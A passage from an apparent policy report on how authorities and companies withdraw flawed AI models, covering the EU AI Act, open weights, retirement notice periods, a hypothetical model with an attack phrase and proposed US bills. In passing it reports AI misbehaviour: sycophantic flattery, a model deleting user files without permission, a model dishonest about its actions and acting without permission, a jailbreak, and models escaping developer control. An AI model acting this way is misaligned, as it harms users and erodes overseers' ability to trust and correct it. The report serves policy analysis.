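Suppose Marlin's maker spent $200 million on computing power to train the model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. To cross the threshold, a customer would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $67 million at the same price per operation. The hospital spent $5,000 fine-tuning Marlin to write discharge letters, less than 1/13,000 of that amount. A technology company that continued Marlin's training with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be above the threshold.

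Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the guidelines set a substitute threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations. It applies if the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure and the original model has systemic risk. For Marlin, this is one-thirtieth of the ordinary threshold, and reaching it would cost a little over $2 million. A developer's secrecy can therefore make more of its customers count as providers. That seems strange, although the Commission had to choose some number.

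A customer that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's duties only for its modification. For example, it would have to document its own changes and training data, but would not have to reconstruct how Marlin's maker trained the original.

The hospital's small fine-tune could count as a new model, because a recital in the AI Act describes models as being modified or fine-tuned "into new models". If it does, no one may be answerable for it under the rules on models, since the hospital isn't a provider and Marlin's maker didn't make the change. The better reading is probably that it is still Marlin for this purpose. Otherwise, customers could put copies beyond the Commission's reach by briefly fine-tuning them. The Commission could reduce the doubt by asking the provider to withdraw the model "including customised versions on services it controls or supplies".

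Whether the provider can carry out the order depends on where the fine-tune is stored. If it is on the provider's own servers, the provider can disable it. If it is on a reseller's servers, the provider has to ask the reseller to disable it. If the hospital runs it on its own servers, the provider can ask the hospital to stop using it, and can end the hospital's licence if the contract allows. The hospital would probably comply, since it has patients and a reputation to protect, but Article 93 doesn't oblige it to.

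### Products and the national authorities

Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily stop the products built on it. GitHub's Copilot kept working after it lost Fable because its users could switch to other Claude models. A start-up that relied entirely on Fable would have been worse off. An authority can also remove a dangerous product from the market without withdrawing the model.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the "operator" to correct the fault, withdraw the system or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days. The operator must take this action for every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU.

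The term "operator" includes providers, importers, distributors and deployers, so Article 79 covers many more parties than Article 93. An authority could direct an order to the company that made a product, the company that sells it, or a business that uses it.

If the operator doesn't act in time, the national authority must ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country, then tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

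In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, transferred supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The amendments made that power exclusive and extended it to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. They also put the AI Office in charge of supervising systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. There are several exceptions, including critical infrastructure and products covered by EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices.

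| Product | Who can order its withdrawal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marlin's own chatbot | AI Office | The same company made the model and the system |
| A tutoring app by a sister company of Marlin's maker | AI Office | Both companies belong to the same group |
| A recruitment tool that a Lyon start-up built on Marlin | French authority | A different company made the system |
| A safety controller for power grids by Marlin's maker | National authority | Critical infrastructure is an exception |
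| A medical device by Marlin's maker | National authority | Product-safety laws already cover it |

The split depends more on company ownership than on danger. If the odd phrase worked in both the chatbot and the Lyon recruitment tool, the AI Office would handle the chatbot and France the recruitment tool, even though the fault was in the model they share. It would be simpler for the Commission to deal with the model itself, as long as both products use the hosted version.

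National authorities keep a role in the cases they have lost to the AI Office. They can ask the office to investigate. It is supposed to tell them without undue delay whether it will, but it has up to four months, which is a long time if a chatbot is dangerous. The office must also notify a country's authority before it withdraws or recalls a system from that country's market. In May 2026, before the amendments passed, Christoph warned that the additional systems would further strain an office that was already short of staff.

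The national power is also weaker for now because the Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, authorities will have fewer breaches to rely on under Article 79, mostly breaches of the Act's bans and transparency rules.

### Open weights after withdrawal

If Marlin's maker has published the weights, a withdrawal can end official distribution, but a recall would depend on everyone who already has a copy cooperating.

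In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took the weights down within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before a release. By then other people had downloaded the files, and they soon uploaded copies under their own accounts. Some commercial services later offered the largest published version to paying customers.

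Microsoft couldn't easily have objected, because it had released the published models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and share them and is irrevocable as long as users follow its terms. No authority had ordered the removal, but an order to Microsoft would have faced the same problem, since the company had already given up its right to recall the copies. A developer could choose a licence that ends when an authority requires withdrawal. That would give the developer a legal claim against a business that kept using the model openly, but it would do little to stop a criminal.

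People who re-upload Marlin unchanged probably don't become its providers under the AI Act, because they didn't develop it, so the Commission couldn't send them a request under Article 93. It couldn't send one to the repository either. The rules on AI systems go further, because they let market surveillance authorities require a website to remove content about a product when the risk is serious and nothing else works. The authorities can then have internet companies restrict access to the site. The Omnibus gave the AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises. But it is doubtful that these powers cover a file of weights, which is a model rather than a system.

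One possible addressee is a European company that builds the downloaded model into a product. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that puts a model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Marlin's maker might announce such an exclusion after a withdrawal. The guidelines don't clearly cover a model that was on sale in the EU before the exclusion, but if they apply, the Commission could fine the European company.

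Stopping official distribution still has some value. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can stop offering them. In July 2026, for example, Google Cloud announced that it would retire its hosted versions of 16 open models in October, including four of DeepSeek's. People with the weights and enough hardware could keep running them. If the main hosts voluntarily dropped Marlin, casual misuse would become harder, but a well-funded group that had kept the weights would be largely unaffected.

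EU legislators have accepted that open release limits what a provider can do. In the recital explaining the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, they expect providers to respond when users get round a safeguard. But the response only has to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and they cite "open-source releases" as an example. A court could apply the same reasoning to a recall and ask whether Marlin's maker had done what it still could, such as deleting its files, warning known users and asking repositories to remove copies.

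### Can the provider keep using the model itself?

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider ordered to withdraw a model from the market could probably keep using it for some internal work, such as writing code or training a successor. The Commission's power in Article 93 concerns a model's place on the market. According to a recital, a provider's own model does not count as being on the market when the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

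Withdrawing only the public copies of a model makes sense if the danger comes from customers, but less so if it comes from the model itself, for example because the model tries to break out of the company's systems. The model would still be running inside the company, where its developers give it the most access. SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to stop internal copies as well.

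According to Anthropic, the US order of June 2026 covered internal use by the company's foreign employees but not by its American employees working in the United States.

### What an EU order does outside the EU

An EU withdrawal order applies only to the EU market. Marlin's maker could comply by blocking access from the 27 member states and still serve a hospital in Zurich or Chicago. Blocking by location is fairly easy, as the Italian ChatGPT case showed, though some users would get around it.

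Business customers are harder to locate. A Spanish insurer might call Marlin from servers in Virginia through an account held by its American subsidiary, then use the answers in Madrid. The Commission would need to specify whether the provider should use the location of the customer, the server or the people who use the answers. The Act's rules on *systems* already address part of this problem, because they cover providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The Spanish authority could therefore act against the insurer's system even if the model stayed available in Virginia.

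The Commission could try to request a worldwide withdrawal, but its legal basis would be weak. In a 2019 case about the right to have search results removed, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require Google to remove links from all its sites worldwide, though it did not forbid national authorities to order this. Article 93 refers to "the market", and the Act covers the EU's market, so a provider could reasonably argue that the Commission has no power over sales in Brazil.

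US export law instead controls what leaves the country and what foreigners receive. AWS's Bedrock service had been offering Fable from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm. When AWS revoked access in all regions, customers of the Stockholm data centre also lost the model, although no European authority had asked for that.

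## Is a legal order faster than a company retiring its own model?

A legal order can take a model offline months sooner than a planned retirement, for which companies usually give at least 60 days' notice. An order saves little time when the company itself wants to act quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed a faulty update to its GPT-4o model about two days after recognising the problem. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than five hours after the US government's letter arrived. Orders make the biggest difference when a company knows about a serious flaw but would prefer to keep selling the model.

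### Four parts of the delay

The time needed to remove a flawed model is the sum of four periods:

removal time = detection + decision + compliance + tail

Detection runs from the release of the flawed model until someone who could act on the flaw learns of it. Decision runs from then until the company or an authority decides to remove the model. Compliance runs from that decision until the provider's main service ends, including any notice period for customers. The tail runs from then until the last copy stops running, for example on a reseller's machines. The tail may never end if anyone keeps downloaded weights, so the totals below count only copies that the provider and its business partners control.

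An authority can save the most time on compliance, because it can require a provider to skip the usual notice. It can shorten the decision stage only if it decides sooner than the company would have. It can also shorten the time the model remains available through resellers if they cooperate, as they did in June 2026. But a withdrawal order does not speed up detection, for which authorities depend on other powers, such as information requests and duties to report incidents.

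### How much notice do companies give?

Companies mostly retire models to free computing capacity for newer ones, so they have no reason to rush. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and all five retirement notices it issued in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. In 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and three months for specialised versions and image generators. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI doesn't always seem to give the notice it promises. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API on 14 January, three months later, and a developer complained on the OpenAI community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

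Google's notice periods vary even more. Developers using its Gemini API had 103 days to move off Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2026 but 11 days to move off Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On 8 October Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash to newer models, and its changelog shows no earlier warning. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for eight weeks.

The big cloud services plan retirements further ahead. When Google Cloud releases a model, it usually sets a retirement date about a year away, and it blocks new access a month before that date. Microsoft schedules retirement for 18 months after launch and emails customers at least 60 days beforehand, or 30 days for previews. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, customers get either six months' or 45 days' notice, with six months for most models. AWS says models launched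 before then stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months after launch.

A company could still retire a model faster than these periods suggest. OpenAI makes an exception where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and AWS applies the same exception to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock. Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has security or compliance problems. Anthropic's deprecation page mentions no such exception, though its contracts may contain one.

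### The long tail of a planned retirement

A company can take many months to fully retire its own model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but let business customers keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Some versions will remain in the API until January 2027. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by May 2026, customers who fine-tuned one of those versions on its cloud can keep running the result until 1 October 2027, almost 20 months after the model left ChatGPT. On OpenAI's own platform, fine-tuned models stop working when the base model does.

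Planned retirement dates also slip and conflict. In September 2026, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of one Gemini image model by more than five months. A forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, had reported an October 2026 date for Flash-Lite on one Google platform and no shutdown date on another.

Some customers can keep using a model after its official retirement. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again one day. An authority that wanted to withdraw a model permanently would have to prohibit all of this in its order.

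### What a company can do in an emergency

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

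By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

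Detection therefore took about three days, the decision took at most a day, and compliance took another day plus a few hours. The episode lasted around five days, and users had a partial fix before the end of the fourth day.

OpenAI could have avoided the problem altogether, because some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It had no test for sycophancy, and it later said the release was "the wrong call". A regulator would probably not have done better, since it would have had the same reassuring results and less contact with the testers.

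The best-documented case from 2026 involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the models. These changes did not affect the API.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning time because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Users soon reported that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, then restored the old default on 7 April, after 34 days. It took most of that time to decide, because it knew about the complaints but still believed the change was worth keeping.

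On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug. The company meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour, but the software kept clearing it at every turn after that, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days. Detection was the slow part, because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff, who needed more than a week to find the cause.

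The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic removed it after four days, as soon as a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

These were faults in quality, and Anthropic would presumably have acted faster if people had been in danger. Still, it had a strong commercial reason to fix them. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

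### The times side by side

The table puts these cases next to the government actions and EU procedures from earlier sections. The times don't all start at the same point, so the second column gives the start and end of each.

| Case or route | Start and end | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned retirement, Anthropic | Notice to shutdown | 60 days | Company's minimum |
| Planned retirement, OpenAI | Notice to shutdown | 6 months, or 3 for specialised versions | Company's minimum |
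| Planned retirement, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Notice to shutdown | 103 days | Measured |
| Planned retirement, Microsoft | Notice to shutdown | 60 days, or 30 for previews | Company's minimum |
| Planned retirement, Bedrock | Notice to shutdown | 6 months or 45 days | Company's minimum |
| GPT-4o rollback, 2025 | Problem clear to old version restored | About 2 days | Measured |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Faulty change to reversal | 4, 15 and 34 days | Measured |
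| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States | Letter to shutdown | Under 5 hours | Measured |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Order to block | About a day | Measured |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | First inquiry to end of new downloads | About 2 weeks | Measured |
| EU ordinary request, no evaluation | Start of hearing to request | 10 working days | Legal minimum |
| EU ordinary request, with evaluation | First report of the flaw to request | 11 weeks | Estimate |
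| EU urgent request | Evidence of danger to request | Within a day | Estimate |

The EU figures end when the Commission makes its request, so they exclude the time the provider takes to comply. The estimates are still untested by any actual withdrawal request, and the real times could be much longer.

The difference between the five hours for Fable and the two days for GPT-4o is also not good evidence that the order sped things up, because the companies had different tasks. Anthropic only had to switch its models off, while OpenAI had to put another version in place for everyone using ChatGPT and keep the service running. A company that only wanted to stop a hosted model could probably do it in a few hours without an order.

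### The same flaw by four routes

Suppose Marlin has been on sale for 30 days when a researcher finds the odd phrase. The researcher tells the company and the authorities on day 0, and attackers have already used the phrase against a hospital. Marlin carries systemic risk, and its maker is American. Customers use it through the company's own service and one cloud reseller, and the company has not published the weights.

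**Deprecation.** The company takes a week to decide, then announces that it will shut Marlin down in 60 days. The reseller gives its customers six months from the same announcement, so its copy runs for 122 days after the company's service ends.

The company decides within a day to roll back the model. It checks that the phrase doesn't work on the previous version and restores that version the next day. The reseller does the same a day later.

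For an EU interim measure, the Commission needs five days to reproduce the flaw, make a first finding of infringement and draft its decision. The company then blocks EU customers within a day. The reseller takes two more days because the decision doesn't bind it directly.

The US Commerce Department sends an is-informed letter after a day, roughly as it did in June. The company shuts Marlin down in about six hours, and the reseller follows six hours later.

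| Days spent on | Detection | Decision | Compliance | Tail | Total | Total after day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 30 | 7 | 60 | 122 | 219 | 189 |
| Rollback | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33 | 3 |
| EU interim measure | 30 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 38 | 8 |
| Is-informed letter | 30 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 31.5 | 1.5 |

All the numbers in this table are assumptions, but the gaps between them are wide enough to draw some conclusions. Deprecation is plainly the wrong way to deal with a dangerous flaw, and either kind of order would be about six months faster. The letter is a day and a half faster than the rollback, but it leaves the hospital that uses Marlin to write discharge letters without a working model. The interim measure is slower than the rollback and covers only the EU.

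The comparison depends heavily on how long the company takes to decide. If Marlin's maker took two weeks to decide on the rollback, the flawed version would last 16 days after day 0, twice as long as under the interim measure. With these numbers, the two routes take equally long if the company needs six days to decide. The legal route takes longer if the company finds the phrase itself and tells nobody, because the Commission can't start work until it hears about the flaw.

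Detection takes up most of the total time in the three fast routes. Finding the phrase a week earlier would have shortened users' exposure more than replacing the rollback with a letter. This suggests that testing models and encouraging people to report faults may shorten exposure more than faster orders would, at least where the company is willing to act.

### Would the company have acted anyway?

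The best argument for legal orders is that a company may know about a flaw and keep selling the model. Marlin brings in about €27 million a day, so its maker's managers would have a strong incentive to try another filter before switching the model off, and to believe anyone who said the filter would work.

Users can also pressure a company to keep a model. VentureBeat describes a passionate movement to save GPT-4o from retirement, which one person in its report saw as a sign that the model had become too good at catering to people's preferences. It is especially hard for a company to remove a flaw that customers enjoy. OpenAI did reverse the April 2025 update, but it gave up very little because it had an almost identical version ready.

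Companies sometimes leave models with known faults on the market. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records reports from several developers that GPT-5.6 deleted their files and databases without permission. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. In November, OpenAI's deprecation page did not list GPT-5.6 among its coming shutdowns, though the company may have dealt with the problem another way. The design company ZURB reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit content, which Anthropic prohibits, in all ten of its attempts. Anthropic still lists that model as active.

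Both examples are far less serious than a model helping someone attack a hospital, and few regulators would withdraw a popular model over them. But they show that companies weigh a fault against the cost of removing the model, and sometimes keep the model available despite the fault. A regulator would give more weight to the harm to outsiders than a company with revenue at stake would.

The argument that orders are needed to override notice periods is less convincing, because many companies already make exceptions for safety. An order could still help a willing company by letting it tell angry customers that the law required the withdrawal. When Fable went offline, Legion LegalTech sued the government over its lost access.

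Sceptics of orders reply that the company usually sees a flaw first and is the only one that can turn the model off. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports them. The model had been due out in October 2026, but OpenAI said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Because OpenAI held the model back before the public had access to it, a withdrawal order could not have improved on the company's decision.

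Outsiders sometimes find flaws before the company does. Users noticed the problems with Claude Code while Anthropic's own tests failed to reproduce them, Amazon found the Fable jailbreak, and developers reported the deleted files. But companies have the logs and engineers to confirm a report quickly, and they often hear about a fault before any official does.

The claim about the switch is much stronger. Even in June 2026, the government's role ended with a letter. Staff at Anthropic and its resellers did the rest, and they could have acted the day before. OpenAI also had a milder tool, the system prompt, which it changed within hours. An official could ask for such a fix but would struggle to write one without knowing the model well.

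An order seems likely to be faster only in the fairly few cases where the danger is serious, removal is expensive, and the company doubts the evidence or hopes for a cheaper fix. Those may also be the cases that matter most. The June order is an awkward example, because what has become public suggests the company was right to doubt the evidence.

### Does the threat of an order make companies act sooner?

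Threats appear to work quickly when the change is easy to make. TikTok suspended its rewards programme two days after the European Commission said it intended to order a suspension. Within days of Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok, X announced new limits on editing images of real people.

The evidence is weaker when the whole product is at stake. luckyd3v points out in the blog post *Claude Fable 5, Grok, & the Letter That Only Got Sent Once* that Grok kept running after the two bans, a French raid on the company's local office, and a call from 54 members of the European Parliament to pull it. In June 2026 Anthropic apparently let the disputed 90-minute deadline pass and took its models down only after the letter arrived. Ninety minutes is very little time to consider such a demand, so this doesn't prove that a better-prepared threat would fail. Tesla agreed to its Autopilot recall after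 a regulator said it expected one, but by then the investigation had lasted more than two years.

Companies also act without a legal threat. Anthropic launched Fable with a hidden limit on its usefulness for AI research. It walked back the policy a day later, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). OpenAI has taken more costly steps. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, according to ZURB. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when ZURB wrote.

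This makes it hard to tell how much the threat of an order contributes. News that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra came 17 days after a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. The warning may have given OpenAI's safety staff more influence, but the reports attribute the decision to the model's faults and mention no pressure from regulators. The clearest example of a threat affecting an AI company is probably OpenAI's decision in June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. That decision restricted a new model, so it is weak evidence of how fast a company would remove one already in use.

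The threat of a shutdown might slow the detection of flaws. If reporting a jailbreak can lead to a worldwide shutdown the next day, a company has a reason to investigate less thoroughly or withhold what it finds. No one has measured whether this has happened since June. A legal duty to report would limit the effect, but it can't make a company look for flaws.

### How much changes while an authority decides?

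A slow order may arrive after customers have moved to a newer model. Anthropic sets the earliest retirement date of each recent model one year after launch, so its deprecation page also shows when each one launched. It launched five Opus models between February and September 2026, on average 57 days apart. Google released four Flash models between May and September, on average 35 days apart.

At that pace, Marlin would probably no longer be its maker's newest model by the end of an eleven-week EU case. A 60-day notice period is about as long as Anthropic takes to release another Opus. A rollback or an interim measure would be over long before the next release.

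An order can still be useful after a newer version is released. All five of those Opus models were still active in early December 2026, and customers who had built software on the oldest could keep using it. The successor may have the same flaw, in which case the Commission would want its request to cover both models. But the longer a case takes, the fewer people a withdrawal of the original model will affect.

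Delay also makes the model's abilities less unusual. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks.

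If that trend continues, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over a delay of *d* days. It would grow by about 5% during the eight days of the interim measure, 45% during a 60-day notice period and 60% during an eleven-week EU case. It would roughly triple over the six months that a reseller may keep a retired model.

These figures describe the best models available at each date, and the length of the software tasks a model can complete is only a rough guide to the danger of cyberattacks. Marlin would not become more capable while the Commission deliberated, but more models would become able to do the same things. On day 0, Marlin might be one of two or three models able to write a working attack on a hospital network, and withdrawing it would take away much of what attackers can use. Six months later, ordinary models might have the same ability, including some with downloadable weights.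 Withdrawing Marlin would then protect hospitals much less, unless the safeguards on those other models were holding.

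## Who should be able to order a withdrawal, and under what safeguards?

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the Commerce Department the power to stop a dangerous AI model, but none had become law by 6 December 2026. Supporters and critics of the June order against Anthropic disagree mostly about what officials should have to prove, and to whom. In an emergency, an official probably needs to be able to act first and justify the order afterwards. Most of the safeguards critics want would then cause little delay, because they apply once the model is offline.

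### The case for a power in statute

Days before the government took Anthropic's models offline, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of an advanced model if third-party assessment shows that its risks are unacceptable. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June order fell well short of these conditions. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, reported the jailbreak, and the government has not published its own assessment.

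Amodei's principle leaves most of the detail open. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the three proposals, and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. A company can sincerely support a power to block models and still want conditions on its use that officials could rarely meet.

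In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Public Citizen and other campaign groups asked for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how open to be.

### The case for acting at once

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the June order as a reluctant last resort. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had put sales ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told the House that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks.

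Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives a more general argument for the government's side without taking that side. A government can't "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

That argument is strong for a model whose weights are about to become public, but weaker for a hosted model like Fable, which the company can still switch off next week. For a hosted model, the case for acting at once depends on what attackers might do in the meantime, or on whether a rival is training a copy on the model's answers.

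### The case against the June order

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order unworkable, selective and a bad precedent. It argued that export controls depend on physical goods that inspectors can track, whereas anyone can hide their location online, and an American could forward a model's answers to a foreigner. It also pointed out that the government had put no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same technique reportedly worked on it.

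The first objection applies to sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do. But Anthropic switched off both of its models within five hours, so the objection doesn't show that governments can't stop a hosted model. The complaint about selective treatment is harder to answer because the government has never explained why Anthropic's models needed controls and comparable ones did not.

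R Street also warned that other countries would see American models as a liability if the US government could cut off access without giving reasons, and that any later administration could use the same power against a company it disliked. A statute wouldn't entirely remove the first worry, but foreign customers could read the conditions for a withdrawal before they signed a contract.

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must write "meaningful standards and a defined process". Hoefer notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests advanced models, but that no published standard links the results to restrictions.

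R Street and Amodei both want durable, predictable rules and protection from arbitrary decisions, but they would probably disagree about how dangerous a model must be before an official can stop it.

### Three designs in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of her revised version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. The details here come from the July text, so the revision may change some of them.

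The MONITOR Act is a Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both proposals with a third.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce |
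| Legal test | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Approval before release | Government safety standards before release; "serious and immediate danger" for an emergency stop |
| Evidence | A written finding, or a preliminary determination for the first 45 days | Assessments by independent organisations | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies |
| Emergency action | A provisional order that takes effect on delivery | Power to block dangerous models | Halting orders, available almost as soon as the law passes |
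| Court review | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Ordinary administrative law, unless the bill provides otherwise | Ordinary administrative law, unless the bill provides otherwise; sponsors promise "due process" |
| Status | Introduced 23 July, under revision | Introduced 3 December | Not yet introduced |

The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. A dispute would then delay a launch, which is much less disruptive than taking away a product that hospitals already use. But a licence doesn't help with a fault that nobody finds until later, such as Marlin's odd phrase. Although independent organisations would assess the models, the regulator would still need enough staff to keep pace with every release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, and adds that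 the government might test models faster and more independently than private assessors, since there are only about five leading companies.

The SAFE AI Act follows that advice by putting government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

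The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers licensed by the government. It would set no binding federal safety standards, so its emergency power matters more than it would in the other two.

According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to order a withdrawal to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Homeland Security knows more than the Commerce Department about attacks on hospitals and power grids, but Commerce already tests models. Consulting the other two officials could delay an order by hours.

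None of these proposals is likely to pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

### How an order would work under the FRONTIER Act

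Suppose the July text had become law and the Secretary of Commerce ordered Marlin's maker to stop supplying the model on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 4 March | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 11 March | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if the company waited until the last day |
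| 14 April | The Secretary replaces the provisional order with a final one, a day before it would lapse |
| 13 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

The order could cover all uses of Marlin or only some, such as use by certain customers or use without a certain safeguard. It would extend to fine-tunes of the model unless it excluded them. It would also bind anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the company. That probably includes a cloud reseller that kept serving Marlin, but not a stranger running downloaded weights. The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly cover such a reseller.

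Violating the order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful. Marlin earns its maker far more than $10 million a day, so the threat of prison might be a stronger deterrent than a single daily fine.

The legal test for a catastrophic risk is demanding. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as helping to develop a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Marlin's ability to write working attacks on hospitals could plausibly meet this test. On the public evidence, the Fable jailbreak probably would not have met it.

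Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. It could ask whether a model adds to what attackers can already do, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability. An agency needs to know a lot about rival models to apply the first test, so it may be tempted to use the second.

The FRONTIER Act mixes the two. It covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which looks like a test of added risk. But it excludes public information only if a similar version is available from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A company could therefore defend itself by showing that the information was in a textbook, but showing only that rival models provided it, which was Anthropic's main defence in June, might fail. Congress should state whether availability from rival models counts, because more and more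 models will be able to do the same dangerous things.

The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The emergency power would not apply to a smaller model with the same fault as Marlin.

### Asking a court to stop development

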